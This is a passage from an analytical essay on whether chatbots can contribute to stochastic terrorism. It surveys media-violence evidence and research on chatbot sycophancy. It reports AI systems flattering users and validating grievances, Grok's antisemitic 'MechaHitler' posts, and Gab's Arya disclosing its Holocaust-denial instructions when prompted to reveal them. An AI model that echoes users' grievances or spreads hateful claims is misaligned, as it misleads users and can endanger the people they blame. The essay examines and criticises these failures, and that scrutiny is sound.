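An earlier draft attracted a lot of criticism in 2018, after the *New York Times* reported that attacks rose by about 50 per cent wherever Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) objected that the correlation was too neat to be an effect of propaganda, and looked more like the result of measuring essentially the same thing twice. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018) mocked a check that used followers of Nutella's German page to estimate how many people used Facebook. The check is quite sensible, because liking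 a chocolate spread has no obvious connection to politics. But it is crude, since Müller and Schwarz could locate an average of only five Nutella followers per municipality. Techdirt also reported the statistician Dean Eckles's complaint that all the robustness checks supported the thesis, when a good paper should keep testing its analysis until it fails.

Facebook and internet outages provide the best reply to these critics. If local hostility caused both the posts and the attacks, cutting people off from Facebook should reduce the posts and leave the attacks unchanged. Müller and Schwarz looked at eight major Facebook outages across Germany and 313 cases in which a municipality had severe internet problems in a given week. During both kinds of disruption, the link between heated weeks and attacks disappeared.

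The local outages are weaker evidence than they appear. The average municipality had an incident about once every 150 weeks, so 313 municipality-weeks would normally include only about two, and still only a few if the outages mostly hit large cities. The national outages cover more incidents, since Germany had about 30 a week, but there were only eight such outages. The weekly comparison also doesn't show whether attacks that didn't happen during an outage happened later. If they did, Facebook affected the timing of attacks more than the rate.

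Müller and Schwarz think social media spreads hostility that has other sources; they don't claim that it causes attacks "out of thin air". In the published version (2021), they add that right-wing posts used narrower and more loaded content than news reports did, which fits the idea that users were hearing their own views repeated.

### Twitter and Donald Trump

Müller and Schwarz next studied the United States, in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2022, published in a journal in 2023). Twitter first became popular at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, in March 2007. People who joined during the festival helped spread it in their home counties, which still had unusually many users years later. Müller and Schwarz compared these counties with the home counties of the festival's Twitter followers who had joined earlier. The two groups of counties were otherwise very similar, so the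 festival raised Twitter use in some of them somewhat as a lottery would.

Before Trump's presidential campaign began in 2015, the extra Twitter use made no difference to trends in anti-Muslim hate crime. Afterwards, a county with Twitter use one standard deviation higher, equivalent to nearly six times as many users, had a 32 per cent larger increase in such crimes. The American Economic Association's summary of the study gives a simpler estimate of 7 per cent more anti-Muslim hate crimes a year, but that estimate does not use the festival and is more open to confounding.

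Two details fit the stochastic terrorism model well. The effect came entirely from crimes with a single perpetrator, and Twitter use was linked to more crimes only in counties with at least one known hate group.

The main objection is that the festival may have attracted people from counties that were about to change for other reasons. Only 155 counties gained early users this way. Müller and Schwarz found no similar pattern for other festivals or for property crimes such as car theft, which weakens the objection. The crime figures come from police reports to the FBI, so a change in victims' willingness to report could also have affected them, although a national survey suggests that willingness had, if anything, fallen slightly.

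Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, repeated the analysis and got the same 32 per cent. This makes a computing error unlikely but does not independently test the claim. They also found a stronger effect in urban areas and a weaker one when they gave more populous counties more weight, so applying the 32 per cent figure to the whole country would be a mistake.

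Müller and Schwarz also tried to measure the effect of Trump's own tweets. In 2017, anti-Muslim hate crimes tended to peak two days after he tweeted about Muslims, but a news story could have caused both the tweets and the crimes. Trump tweeted about Muslims about twice as often on days when he played golf, perhaps because he was thinking less about policy. Müller and Schwarz assumed that his golf outings had no other connection to hate crime and used the outings to isolate the effect of the tweets. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in tweets about Muslims led to about 50 per cent more anti-Muslim hate crimes two days later, while the ordinary correlation implies a rise of only about 2 per cent.

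The large gap between the two estimates and the small sample, which included only 34 negative tweets about Muslims, are reasons for caution. Müller and Schwarz call this part of their work suggestive. The lack of stronger evidence is unfortunate because Trump's tweets are much closer to stochastic terrorism than RTLM's broadcasts were.

A more famous claim comes from the political scientists Ayal Feinberg, Regina Branton and Valerie Martinez-Ebers, who reported in 2019 that counties that hosted a Trump rally in 2016 had a 226 per cent increase in hate incidents over comparable counties that did not. Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton, then doctoral students at Harvard, repeated the analysis and found that Hillary Clinton's rallies seemed to have an even larger effect. This is probably because candidates hold rallies in populous places, which have more hate incidents. Once Lilley and Wheaton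 adjusted for population, they could no longer distinguish the effect of Trump's rallies from zero. The rallies may still have had some effect, but the 226 per cent figure is not good evidence for one.

### Publicity for violent acts

Media coverage of violent acts can also encourage violence, though by a different mechanism from hostile broadcasts. A news report about a suicide or a shooting may make the act easier to imagine, or suggest that it brings attention, usually without demonising anyone.

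The evidence is strongest for suicide. A 2020 review by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, which pooled earlier studies, found that suicides rose by about 13 per cent in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When reports mentioned the method, suicides by that method rose by about 30 per cent. These studies mostly compare periods before and after a death, so they can't fully separate the effect of the coverage from the effects of grief or other events at the time. But the rise in suicides by the reported method is hard to explain without imitation.

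Researchers disagree about whether one mass shooting makes others more likely. Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated in 2015 that each mass killing with firearms in the United States led to an average of at least 0.3 more, and that the raised risk lasted about 13 days. They inferred this from the timing of the killings and did not measure media coverage. In 2018 Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek found no significant evidence of short-term contagion in American mass killings between 2006 and 2013. Mass killings are so rare that chance can easily produce clusters or hide real ones.

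Kupper and colleagues distinguish contagion, which lasts for several weeks after a widely publicised attack, from copycat violence, which can follow months or years later. The textual links they identify between far-right attackers are mostly examples of copycat violence. When a 15-year-old attacked his school in Eslöv, Sweden, in 2021, police found a quotation on his bedroom wall from the live-stream of the Halle attack nearly two years earlier. A Norwegian who attacked a mosque in 2019 had watched a recording of the Christchurch massacre in New Zealand, but decided to act only after reading the killer's manifesto.

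These links are very good evidence that one attacker influenced another but, as in the case of Byron Williams, much weaker evidence about the rate of attacks. Kupper and colleagues selected ten attackers and did not compare them with people who read the same manifestos and did nothing.

### What a private conversation lacks

The evidence that hostile messages can raise the rate of violence is fairly strong for Rwanda and moderately good for Facebook and Twitter. The increases range from about 10 per cent to about a third, usually for a large difference in exposure. Even if exposure raised attacks by 35 per cent, roughly three in four of the attacks among exposed people would have happened anyway. The evidence is strongest for RTLM, which ordered people to kill, and weakest for Trump's tweets, which contained no such orders. The AfD's Facebook page falls in between. Unlike other German parties,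 the AfD had no explicit rules against hateful comments, so some posts may have openly called for violence.

In Rwanda, militia participation barely changed when only a small part of a village could receive RTLM, but rose sharply once coverage passed a certain level. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that people may have reinforced one another when many of them heard the same propaganda at once. This is plausible, but the estimates are imprecise, and only about a tenth of villages had reception across half their area or more.

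The German results also suggest that the link between posts and attacks depends on whom the posts target and how much attention the public is paying. Posts about refugees predicted attacks on refugees, but the AfD page's posts about Muslims or the European Union did not. The link weakened during the European football championship, the Brexit vote and Trump's election, when other news competed for attention.

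The percentages from Rwanda, Germany and the United States cannot be carried over to chatbots. Chatbot users talk in private at different times, and they don't all receive the same message, at least not in the same words. One user might complain about a manager in March and another about a former wife in June. Nobody else hears the reply, so a user cannot take reassurance from knowing that the neighbours heard it too, and no militia leader is nearby to turn it into a plan. A conversation can have a specific target, but the user usually supplies it.

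The same message affects people differently depending on what they already believe, and this finding may carry over best to AI persuasion. Besides the Twitter result for counties with hate groups, Danning cites a study of Nazi radio by Maja Adena and colleagues. The broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities in places with a history of antisemitism, but fewer where antisemitism had been low.

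## Who the originator is when a model speaks

Unlike the words of RTLM's presenters, Glenn Beck or Donald Trump, a chatbot's reply has no obvious source. One company trained the model, another may have given it a personality, millions of people wrote the text it learned from, and the user chose the subject. Whether any of them counts as an originator depends partly on whether an originator must intend the violence and whether the message must be false. Scholars haven't settled either question even for human speakers.

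### Does an originator have to intend violence?

In the original post, G2Geek claimed that Fox News understood the link between its hosts' rhetoric and the attacks that followed. G2Geek wrote, in a line that Angove quotes, that continuing anyway took "something between callous disregard and deliberate intent".

In 2014 G2Geek supported this with an earlier case. In April 2009 Richard Poplawski, described as another fan of Beck's, shot five police officers in Pittsburgh and killed three of them. Beck kept attacking his usual targets, and Byron Williams set out for San Francisco the following year. G2Geek thinks a broadcaster should be warned after one such attack and prosecuted after two.

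It is reasonable to expect more of a speaker who has had a chance to learn from a first attack. But any programme watched by millions will have some violent viewers by chance, so Beck could not have learned much about his effect on the audience from the fact that two attackers were fans.

Amman and Meloy use a looser standard for intent, under which the speaker's state of mind can range from "unwitting naivete" to full knowledge and hope that violence will happen. A person could therefore become a stochastic terrorist by accident on their account, which doesn't fit the usual meaning of "terrorist".

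Angove also discusses a "soft" notion of intent that the terrorism scholar Richard Jackson described in 2011. On this view, people intend whatever outcomes they can be reasonably sure their actions will have, and are responsible for them. This works well for a man who attacks a crowd and then denies that he meant to hurt anyone, but it is harder to apply to a speaker whose connection to the violence is much less direct. Angove still sees a reason to require at least soft intent, because without it the label could cover far too many people, including journalists and minorities whom governments are already inclined to accuse of wrongdoing.

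Soft intent stretches the ordinary meaning of "intent". A dentist knows that an injection will hurt but doesn't intend the pain, and would avoid it if possible. Jackson's notion is about responsibility for foreseen harm, which we usually judge by asking whether the person had a good enough reason to go ahead.

### Does the message have to be false?

In 2012 Floyd Corkins, a gay rights activist, tried to commit a mass killing at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian organisation in Washington. He chose it because the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremists, had listed it as an anti-gay group and marked the council's headquarters on a "Hate Map". Corkins brought fifteen sandwiches from Chick-fil-A, a restaurant chain whose chief executive opposed same-sex marriage, and planned to smear them on the people he killed.

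Hamm and Spaaij include the case among their examples of stochastic terrorism. The Family Research Council called the Law Center reckless, and Hamm and Spaaij neither agree nor disagree. Angove objects that if the case counts, anyone who accurately calls a group hateful risks counting as a terrorist if a stranger then attacks that group. Climate scientists and people who report war crimes would run the same risk.

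Angove's solution is to require that the speech demonise its target falsely or misleadingly. Suppose left-wing activists accuse factory owners of exploiting their workers, and someone attacks an owner. Angove would not call the speech inflammatory if the accusation was true, but might if the activists had invented stories of workers being beheaded or called the owners a different species.

Deciding what is true is difficult because so much political speech is exaggerated or selective. Angove accepts that this would be a serious problem for a policy but thinks it matters less for a theory, and points out that people are quite good at noticing when a salesman is cheating them.

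The truth condition helps in assigning blame but not in predicting violence. Corkins was just as dangerous whether or not the Law Center had described its target correctly. A chatbot could also raise the rate of attacks by agreeing with justified grievances. More often, though, it can't check whether a grievance is justified. If a user says that his former employer has turned the town against him, and the chatbot replies that this is clearly what happened, the reply is misleading even if the story later proves true, because the chatbot had only the user's word for it.

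Angove also worries that searching for an originator puts too much weight on one person. The man who killed ten people in Buffalo in 2022 named no particular broadcaster as his inspiration. His text drew on the "Great Replacement", the conspiracy theory that elites are using migration to replace white populations. Tucker Carlson had promoted the theory repeatedly on Fox News, politicians in several European countries had repeated versions of it, and in one 2022 poll about a third of Americans accepted its core claims. Angove argues that demagogues draw on existing material from newspapers, governments and older prejudices, so blaming a single speaker leaves out most of the cause.

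This is a persuasive account of where the ideas come from. It is less useful for reducing attacks in the next year, because nobody can withdraw a whole culture and correct it.

### The candidates

The model produces the words, but it lacks soft intent because nothing in a single conversation makes violence likely unless the user announces a plan. This holds whether or not a language model can intend anything, which philosophers dispute. In the invented example, the chance that the chatbot would provoke even a susceptible user to attack was one in a million a year. Predicting the harm requires looking across millions of conversations, which only the developer can do.

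The people who wrote the training text are a much less obvious choice of originator, but early research on language models shows why they matter. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) describes tests of GPT-3, which OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT. When asked whether the anonymous figure behind the QAnon conspiracy theory was really a military intelligence official, GPT-3 generated an answer that there was no evidence for it. McGuffie and Newhouse then repeated the question after three sample questions and answers written from a believer's point of view, and GPT-3 generated an answer that QAnon was a high-level government insider. To get comparable extremist text from its predecessor, GPT-2, they had needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training on the manifestos of mass killers.

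They mainly feared that extremists would use an unregulated copy of such a model to mass-produce propaganda. They judged how convincing the text looked and did not test whether it changed any reader's mind. But the QAnon test fairly clearly separates the role of the training text, which supplied the believers' views, from that of the three examples, which determined whether GPT-3 spoke as a believer.

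The people who wrote a model's training text did not choose how the model would use it. Some were extremists who would have welcomed violence, while others were journalists explaining a conspiracy theory to debunk it. None of them could have foreseen the conversation in which the model drew on their writing. Angove's structural point fits them well, because the hostile ideas in a model come from a great many people, hardly any of whom matter individually. The developer, however, decides which text to train the model on and what further training to give it.

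A business or group that builds on someone else's model has more control over what the model says. It usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact (2025) that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. A group that instructs a chatbot to despise immigrants has chosen both the message and the target, so it is an originator in nearly the original sense, even though it never sees the replies.

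Most businesses don't choose a target, but their other choices can still matter. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, tested ten chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. Analysts posed as users drawn to antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, at stages from curiosity to wanting to act, and collected 180 replies from each chatbot. Nomi and Replika, two products sold as companions, uncritically validated what the user said in 49 and 42 per cent of replies, compared with between 3 and 7 per cent for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers had set up the companions to be "judgement-free", edgy and loyal.

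Users can be originators too. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. According to GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, users of the message board 4chan deliberately fed Tay offensive material, and within hours it was publicly denying the Holocaust. Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. The 4chan users largely fit the role of originator, because they picked the targets and wanted strangers to see the results.

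In a private conversation, the user who supplies the grievance is also the only person who reads the reply. Allen (2025), in *You Talkin’ to Me?*, calls the chatbot in such cases "a self-created accomplice". If the user were the originator, originator and receiver would be the same person, and the model of stochastic terrorism would have nothing to explain. The user would also have had the grievance without the chatbot, so any rise in the rate of violence has to come from what the replies add.

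The remaining candidate is the developer, which trains the model's general tendencies, can study conversations in bulk, and can change the model for everyone at once. Because it doesn't write the replies or choose the targets, the case for calling it an originator depends almost entirely on what it knows and how it responds.

### Do developers have soft intent?

A critic could combine Jackson's idea with the statistics of large audiences:

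1. A developer can be reasonably sure that its chatbot leads some users to commit violence they would not otherwise have committed.
2. It could prevent some of this violence by changing the chatbot.
3. It keeps the chatbot unchanged.
4. Anyone who goes ahead while reasonably sure of an outcome intends that outcome, in the soft sense.
5. The developer therefore has soft intent to cause violence.

A chatbot with a billion users will probably help push at least one of them to violence, but so will almost anything that popular. Allen recalls that John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan in 1981, was obsessed with the film *Taxi Driver*, and that Charles Manson found a hidden message in a Beatles album. Every successful film director would have soft intent if it only required being sure that somebody will react violently.

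The critic's argument therefore requires the developer to know something more specific, such as that a particular feature of the chatbot makes violence more likely. Crime figures are unlikely to reveal this if the effect is small, but conversations might. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after concerns that it had become too agreeable and was reinforcing harmful beliefs. OpenAI could see the problem without counting any attacks. Knowing about a plausible cause of harm is still much less than knowing that people have died from it. But a developer shouldn't escape responsibility by refusing to look, so "reasonably sure" ought to include whatever a modest investigation would have shown.

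The developer could probably prevent some violence by changing the chatbot, but a change can also do harm. A chatbot that refused to discuss grudges would never endorse one, but it would also turn away users it might have calmed down. Dukić and colleagues found that Claude consistently de-escalated conversations with simulated extremists, which it could not have done by refusing to talk. They did not test whether this would work on real extremists.

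Developers do change their products in many cases. OpenAI withdrew the update, for example, and neither ChatGPT nor Claude gave a single reply that actively encouraged extremism in the institute's tests. But trying to reduce harm isn't a complete defence. About one reply in 30 from the mainstream chatbots was still high-risk, meaning it at least clearly reinforced a harmful belief. Average risk rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale during a conversation, and the safeguards did not get meaningfully stronger as the simulated user moved closer to violence. The analysts pressed on extremist themes throughout, so the rate in everyday use must be far lower. Even so, a developer that read these results and did nothing would be harder to excuse.

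The product's benefits are the best argument that foreseeing harm is different from intending it. Carmakers know that people will die in their cars, but hardly anyone thinks they intend the deaths, because cars are useful and the makers try to make them safer. But if a carmaker learns that one model has faulty brakes and keeps selling it, the usefulness of cars is no excuse, because the fault doesn't make the car more useful. A chatbot's habit of flattering angry people is more like the faulty brakes, because it adds nothing to the chatbot's usefulness.

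The argument can show that a developer is reckless if the developer knows of a particular fault, has a remedy that would preserve most of the benefits, and decides not to use it. It does not show that developers intend violence. Such recklessness would satisfy the "deliberate or reckless" wording that G2Geek added in 2014, though it might not satisfy a court.

### From Gab's Arya to an ordinary assistant

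Arya is the default chatbot of Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Gilbert reports in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that Arya, when prompted to reveal its instructions, listed the lines "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and "You are against vaccines". Gab had also launched almost 100 other chatbots, including one of Adolf Hitler. Its founder, Andrew Torba, did not deny the accusations and told WIRED, "Clearly, we have built something people want."

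Dukić and colleagues rated 162 of Arya's 180 replies as high-risk. Many of them introduced conspiracy theories that the analyst had not asked about, so Arya was doing more than reflecting its users' views. The few replies that pushed back came when the analyst raised the use of violence. Demonising a group while stopping short of calling for an attack is very close to stochastic terrorism in the narrower sense.

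Gab fits the role of originator well. It has a political message, it chose the targets, and its claims about the Holocaust are false. Torba clearly wants people to adopt these views, although that does not show that he wants anyone to get hurt. The stochastic terrorism model fits Gab's audience least well, because the Antisemitism Research Center, part of a campaign group, describes Gab AI as a fringe tool, and people who seek it out may already agree with it. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, has warned of a more extreme product, a "terrorist chatbot" that extremists build specifically to draw people into their beliefs.

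Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had a much larger audience. Users of X, Musk's social network, can ask it questions in public threads. On July 8, 2025, it falsely identified a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg" and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. CBS News reports that it linked people with surnames like Steinberg, "often Jewish", to anti-white activism and named Hitler as the person best suited to "handle it decisively". It also posted that the identification was wrong but kept using it, sometimes in the same conversation. In other posts, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and said people with "certain surnames" should lose their rights, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, goes on antisemitic tirade*.

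xAI blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes, the update accidentally restored old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and another told it to be engaging. xAI experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, and concluded that they had led Grok to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. The company removed them and published the new system prompt.

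Between them, Elon Musk and xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on its users, its instructions and its training. *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts* quotes xAI as saying that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. But Musk first complained that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and on July 12 he wrote that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (reproduced in Maginative, 2025).

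These explanations are compatible. As with GPT-3 and QAnon, training could have supplied the antisemitic material, while the instructions and the thread brought it out. But users aren't solely to blame, because some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting. xAI was also responsible, since the old instructions were part of its system.

The posts fit the stochastic terrorism model in that they were public, demonised a real group and were false. Praising Hitler for acting "decisively" against Jews is also a fairly clear example of implicature, except that perhaps nobody meant it. No evidence suggests that xAI wanted the posts, and it paused Grok's replies that evening, whereas Beck had attacked the Tides Foundation for 18 months. Recklessness is a more plausible charge. Two months earlier, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, which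 xAI attributed to an unauthorised modification. A second episode so soon is harder to excuse by G2Geek's standard, although the two had different stated causes. Neither CBS News nor Engadget links an attack to the posts.

An ordinary assistant in a private conversation has even less in common with Beck. It has no political aim, and if it demonises someone misleadingly, it does so only to the user who brought that person up. Its readiness to agree, however, is present in every conversation, and the developer may have produced it by training the assistant to please people.

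Allen thinks this kind of chatbot is a more likely near-term danger than one built by terrorists, though still a rare one. The institute's results are consistent with that. The most common problem in the higher-risk replies was endorsing conspiracy theories rather than direct incitement. Among general-purpose assistants, Gemini uncritically validated the user in 24 per cent of its replies. But these are analysts' ratings of text and don't show that a real user would have become more violent.

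"Originator" describes the developer of such an assistant poorly, because the developer may be reckless but has no hostile message to send. The user brings the grievance and the target. The assistant can make both seem more real by repeating them with approval, which is the amplifier's role in the original model of stochastic terrorism.

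## What amplifies a message in private conversations

In the original model of stochastic terrorism, amplifiers add reach, so that more people receive a message, and intensity, so that each person receives it in a stronger or more convincing form. Fox News gave Glenn Beck reach, and his repetition added intensity for anyone who watched regularly. A broadcaster tends to supply both at once, because each repetition reaches some new viewers and reinforces the message for returning ones. A private chatbot reply has only one reader, so any reach or intensity it has must come from other sources.

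### Reach without a repeated message

Most of the reach comes from a shared disposition, a tendency that one model shows in all its conversations, though in different words. Suppose a model tends to agree when users blame other people. It tells one user that her sister does sound manipulative and another that his landlord's letters look like harassment. The two replies differ in wording and target, but they contain the same mistake, as do a great many others.

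Human confidants also take their friends' side, but to varying degrees, and some argue back. When hundreds of millions of people confide in one model, its errors lean in the same direction and don't cancel out. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to The New Republic. If the model wrongly endorsed a grievance in one of every 10,000 replies (an invented figure), it would do so more than 250,000 times a day.

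This kind of reach doesn't direct hostility at any particular group. RTLM's listeners attacked Tutsis, whereas any violence that an agreeable chatbot encouraged would be against people its users know, such as sisters, landlords and former employers. These victims would have little reason to notice that the attacks on them had a common cause.

Private replies can also become public when a user posts a screenshot, which others can share like any other social media post. Publicity can reduce harm as well, since other people can see the reply and object to it.

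Some chatbot characters fall between a broadcast and a private conversation, because one user creates the character and strangers each talk to it privately. Allen reports that thousands of people have talked to chatbots modelled on real murderers, many of them on the companion site Character.ai. Matt Kriner, who runs the Institute for Countering Digital Extremism, says that would-be attackers have re-created the Columbine school shooters as chatbots. In a community that already treats those killers as saints, members could share such a character much as they share manifestos. But Allen thinks most users are just curious, and sees no reason to believe that talking to these characters generally leads to violence.

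News coverage can carry a chatbot's words furthest. The New Republic reported on a Florida man who killed himself after an alleged attempt at a mass-casualty attack, and it printed sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written to him, according to his family's lawsuit. Readers encounter these sentences as a warning, so few are likely to find them persuasive. But studies of suicide reporting suggest that coverage can encourage imitation even when the reporter doesn't intend it.

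### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Intensity comes mainly from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They measured how often replies endorsed the user's past or planned actions, excluding replies that took no side. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user 39 per cent of the time; the models did so far more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

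Cheng and colleagues report that models affirm users 49 per cent more often than humans do. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The human rate was zero because of how they chose the posts, so it makes people look sterner than they are.

A chatbot first learns to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers. In a further stage, called preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores from the reward model. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot may learn to agree.

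Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In an idealised version of preference training, the probability of each reply is multiplied by e^(βr) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the reply's reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. In the simplest case, every reply that agrees with a mistaken user earns the same reward, and every reply that corrects the user earns a reward lower by an amount d. Then

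odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(βd)

Preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on whether the reward favours agreement or correction. If a model agrees with mistaken users 20 per cent of the time before training (odds of 1 to 4), training raises the rate to 40 per cent when βd is 1 and to 65 per cent when βd is 2. If the reward favours corrections instead, so that βd is −1, the rate falls to 8 per cent.

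Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreement with users. They took factual questions in which the user pressed for a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies received a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The bias toward agreement might be worse for personal grievances, because a rater who can look up a fact has no way to check what a user's former wife did.

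Preference training may not be the main cause of sycophancy, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three kinds of sycophancy in three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. By the end of the imitation stage, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The imitation stage also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training.

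These results fit the formula, which allows preference training to have little effect or even to reduce sycophancy. But they don't entirely rule out human approval as a cause. Larger commercial models wrote many of the examples that the small models imitated, and those larger models had been through preference training, so the small models could have picked up a tendency to agree from them. Still, if Yang and colleagues are right, a developer can't blame sycophancy on users' preferences, because the developer chose the examples.

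### The GPT-4o update and newer models

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it later had to withdraw. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Most of this is non-directive, although urging an impulsive action comes close to an instruction. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

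The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

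Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy increases when the person who wrote a message also rates the reply, since someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to mark down the correction. Thumbs-up ratings work this way, so the conjecture might explain why they were risky. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with the conjecture but can't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

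OpenAI failed to catch the problem in testing for a similar reason. Its automated tests gave good results but none tracked sycophancy before release, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong. The episode is also the clearest example of a shared disposition. One decision changed how ChatGPT treated its users within two days, and at anything close to 2.5 billion prompts a day, the model would give several billion replies over even a long weekend.

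Newer models are less sycophantic in some ways. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had largely disappeared. Models now rarely abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, but their tendency to praise whatever the user prefers has grown stronger. This is a problem for conversations about grievances, which usually have no correct answer to defend. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. Developers can evidently overcorrect, and a user who feels lectured may switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

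Sycophancy scores can also mislead, because a model may accept a user's mistake either to please the user or because it lacks the knowledge to correct it. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates the two. Of the models it tested, Llama failed mainly through lack of knowledge, Qwen mainly through sycophancy, and GPT through a mixture of both. More knowledge would help Llama with facts, but general knowledge would not help a chatbot determine whether a particular man's employer has been spreading rumours about him.

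### How a suspicion can grow

Sycophancy could do more harm over a long conversation than in a single reply, because each answer affects what the user writes next. For the man with the former employer, the loop might run as follows:

1. He writes that his former employer may have been talking about him around town.
2. The chatbot replies that the pattern does look deliberate, and perhaps adds a reason he hadn't thought of.
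3. He becomes more certain, and starts to treat ambiguous events, such as a neighbour's silence, as further proof.
4. He returns and writes that the whole town is in on it.
5. The chatbot takes this stronger claim as its new starting point and confirms it as well.

None of these replies contains an instruction, and each is only slightly worse than the one before.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, ask whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she adjusts her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She wants to know whether some claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided at 50 per cent. In each round:

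- The user states an opinion. If she is 70 per cent sure of one answer, she has a 70 per cent chance of stating that one.
- The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth.
- The chatbot reports one piece. With a fixed probability, π, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
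- The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds in favour of one answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The first supporting report raises the user's confidence from 50 to 60 per cent, and the second raises it to 69 per cent. Once she has heard 12 more reports for an answer than against it, she is over 99 per cent sure. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if the answer is false.

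The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, spirals almost never happened. They were significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic just 10 per cent of the time. When it was always sycophantic, half of the users spiralled. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer people, so the feedback between user and chatbot caused some of the harm.

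Two obvious remedies helped but did not solve the problem. A chatbot that could report only true evidence still caused extra spirals, because it could choose which truths to mention. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic spiralled much less often, and they did best against a very sycophantic chatbot because its sycophancy was easy to detect. When Chandra and colleagues combined the remedies, a chatbot that was sycophantic at least 20 per cent of the time still caused more spirals than an impartial one. Among these wary users, selected truths caused more spirals than invented evidence, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

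The word "ideal" describes only the user's reasoning. An unwarned user starts from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial, so her mistakes aren't very surprising. The results for warned users are more interesting, but the increases are small. The simulated user also has no friends, newspapers or search engine, any of which could supply evidence that the chatbot didn't select. The simulation ends with a belief, and most people who hold an alarming belief never attack anyone. The simulation shows that the loop doesn't require a foolish or unwell user, but it doesn't measure how often the loop occurs among real users.

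### What agreement does to people in a conflict

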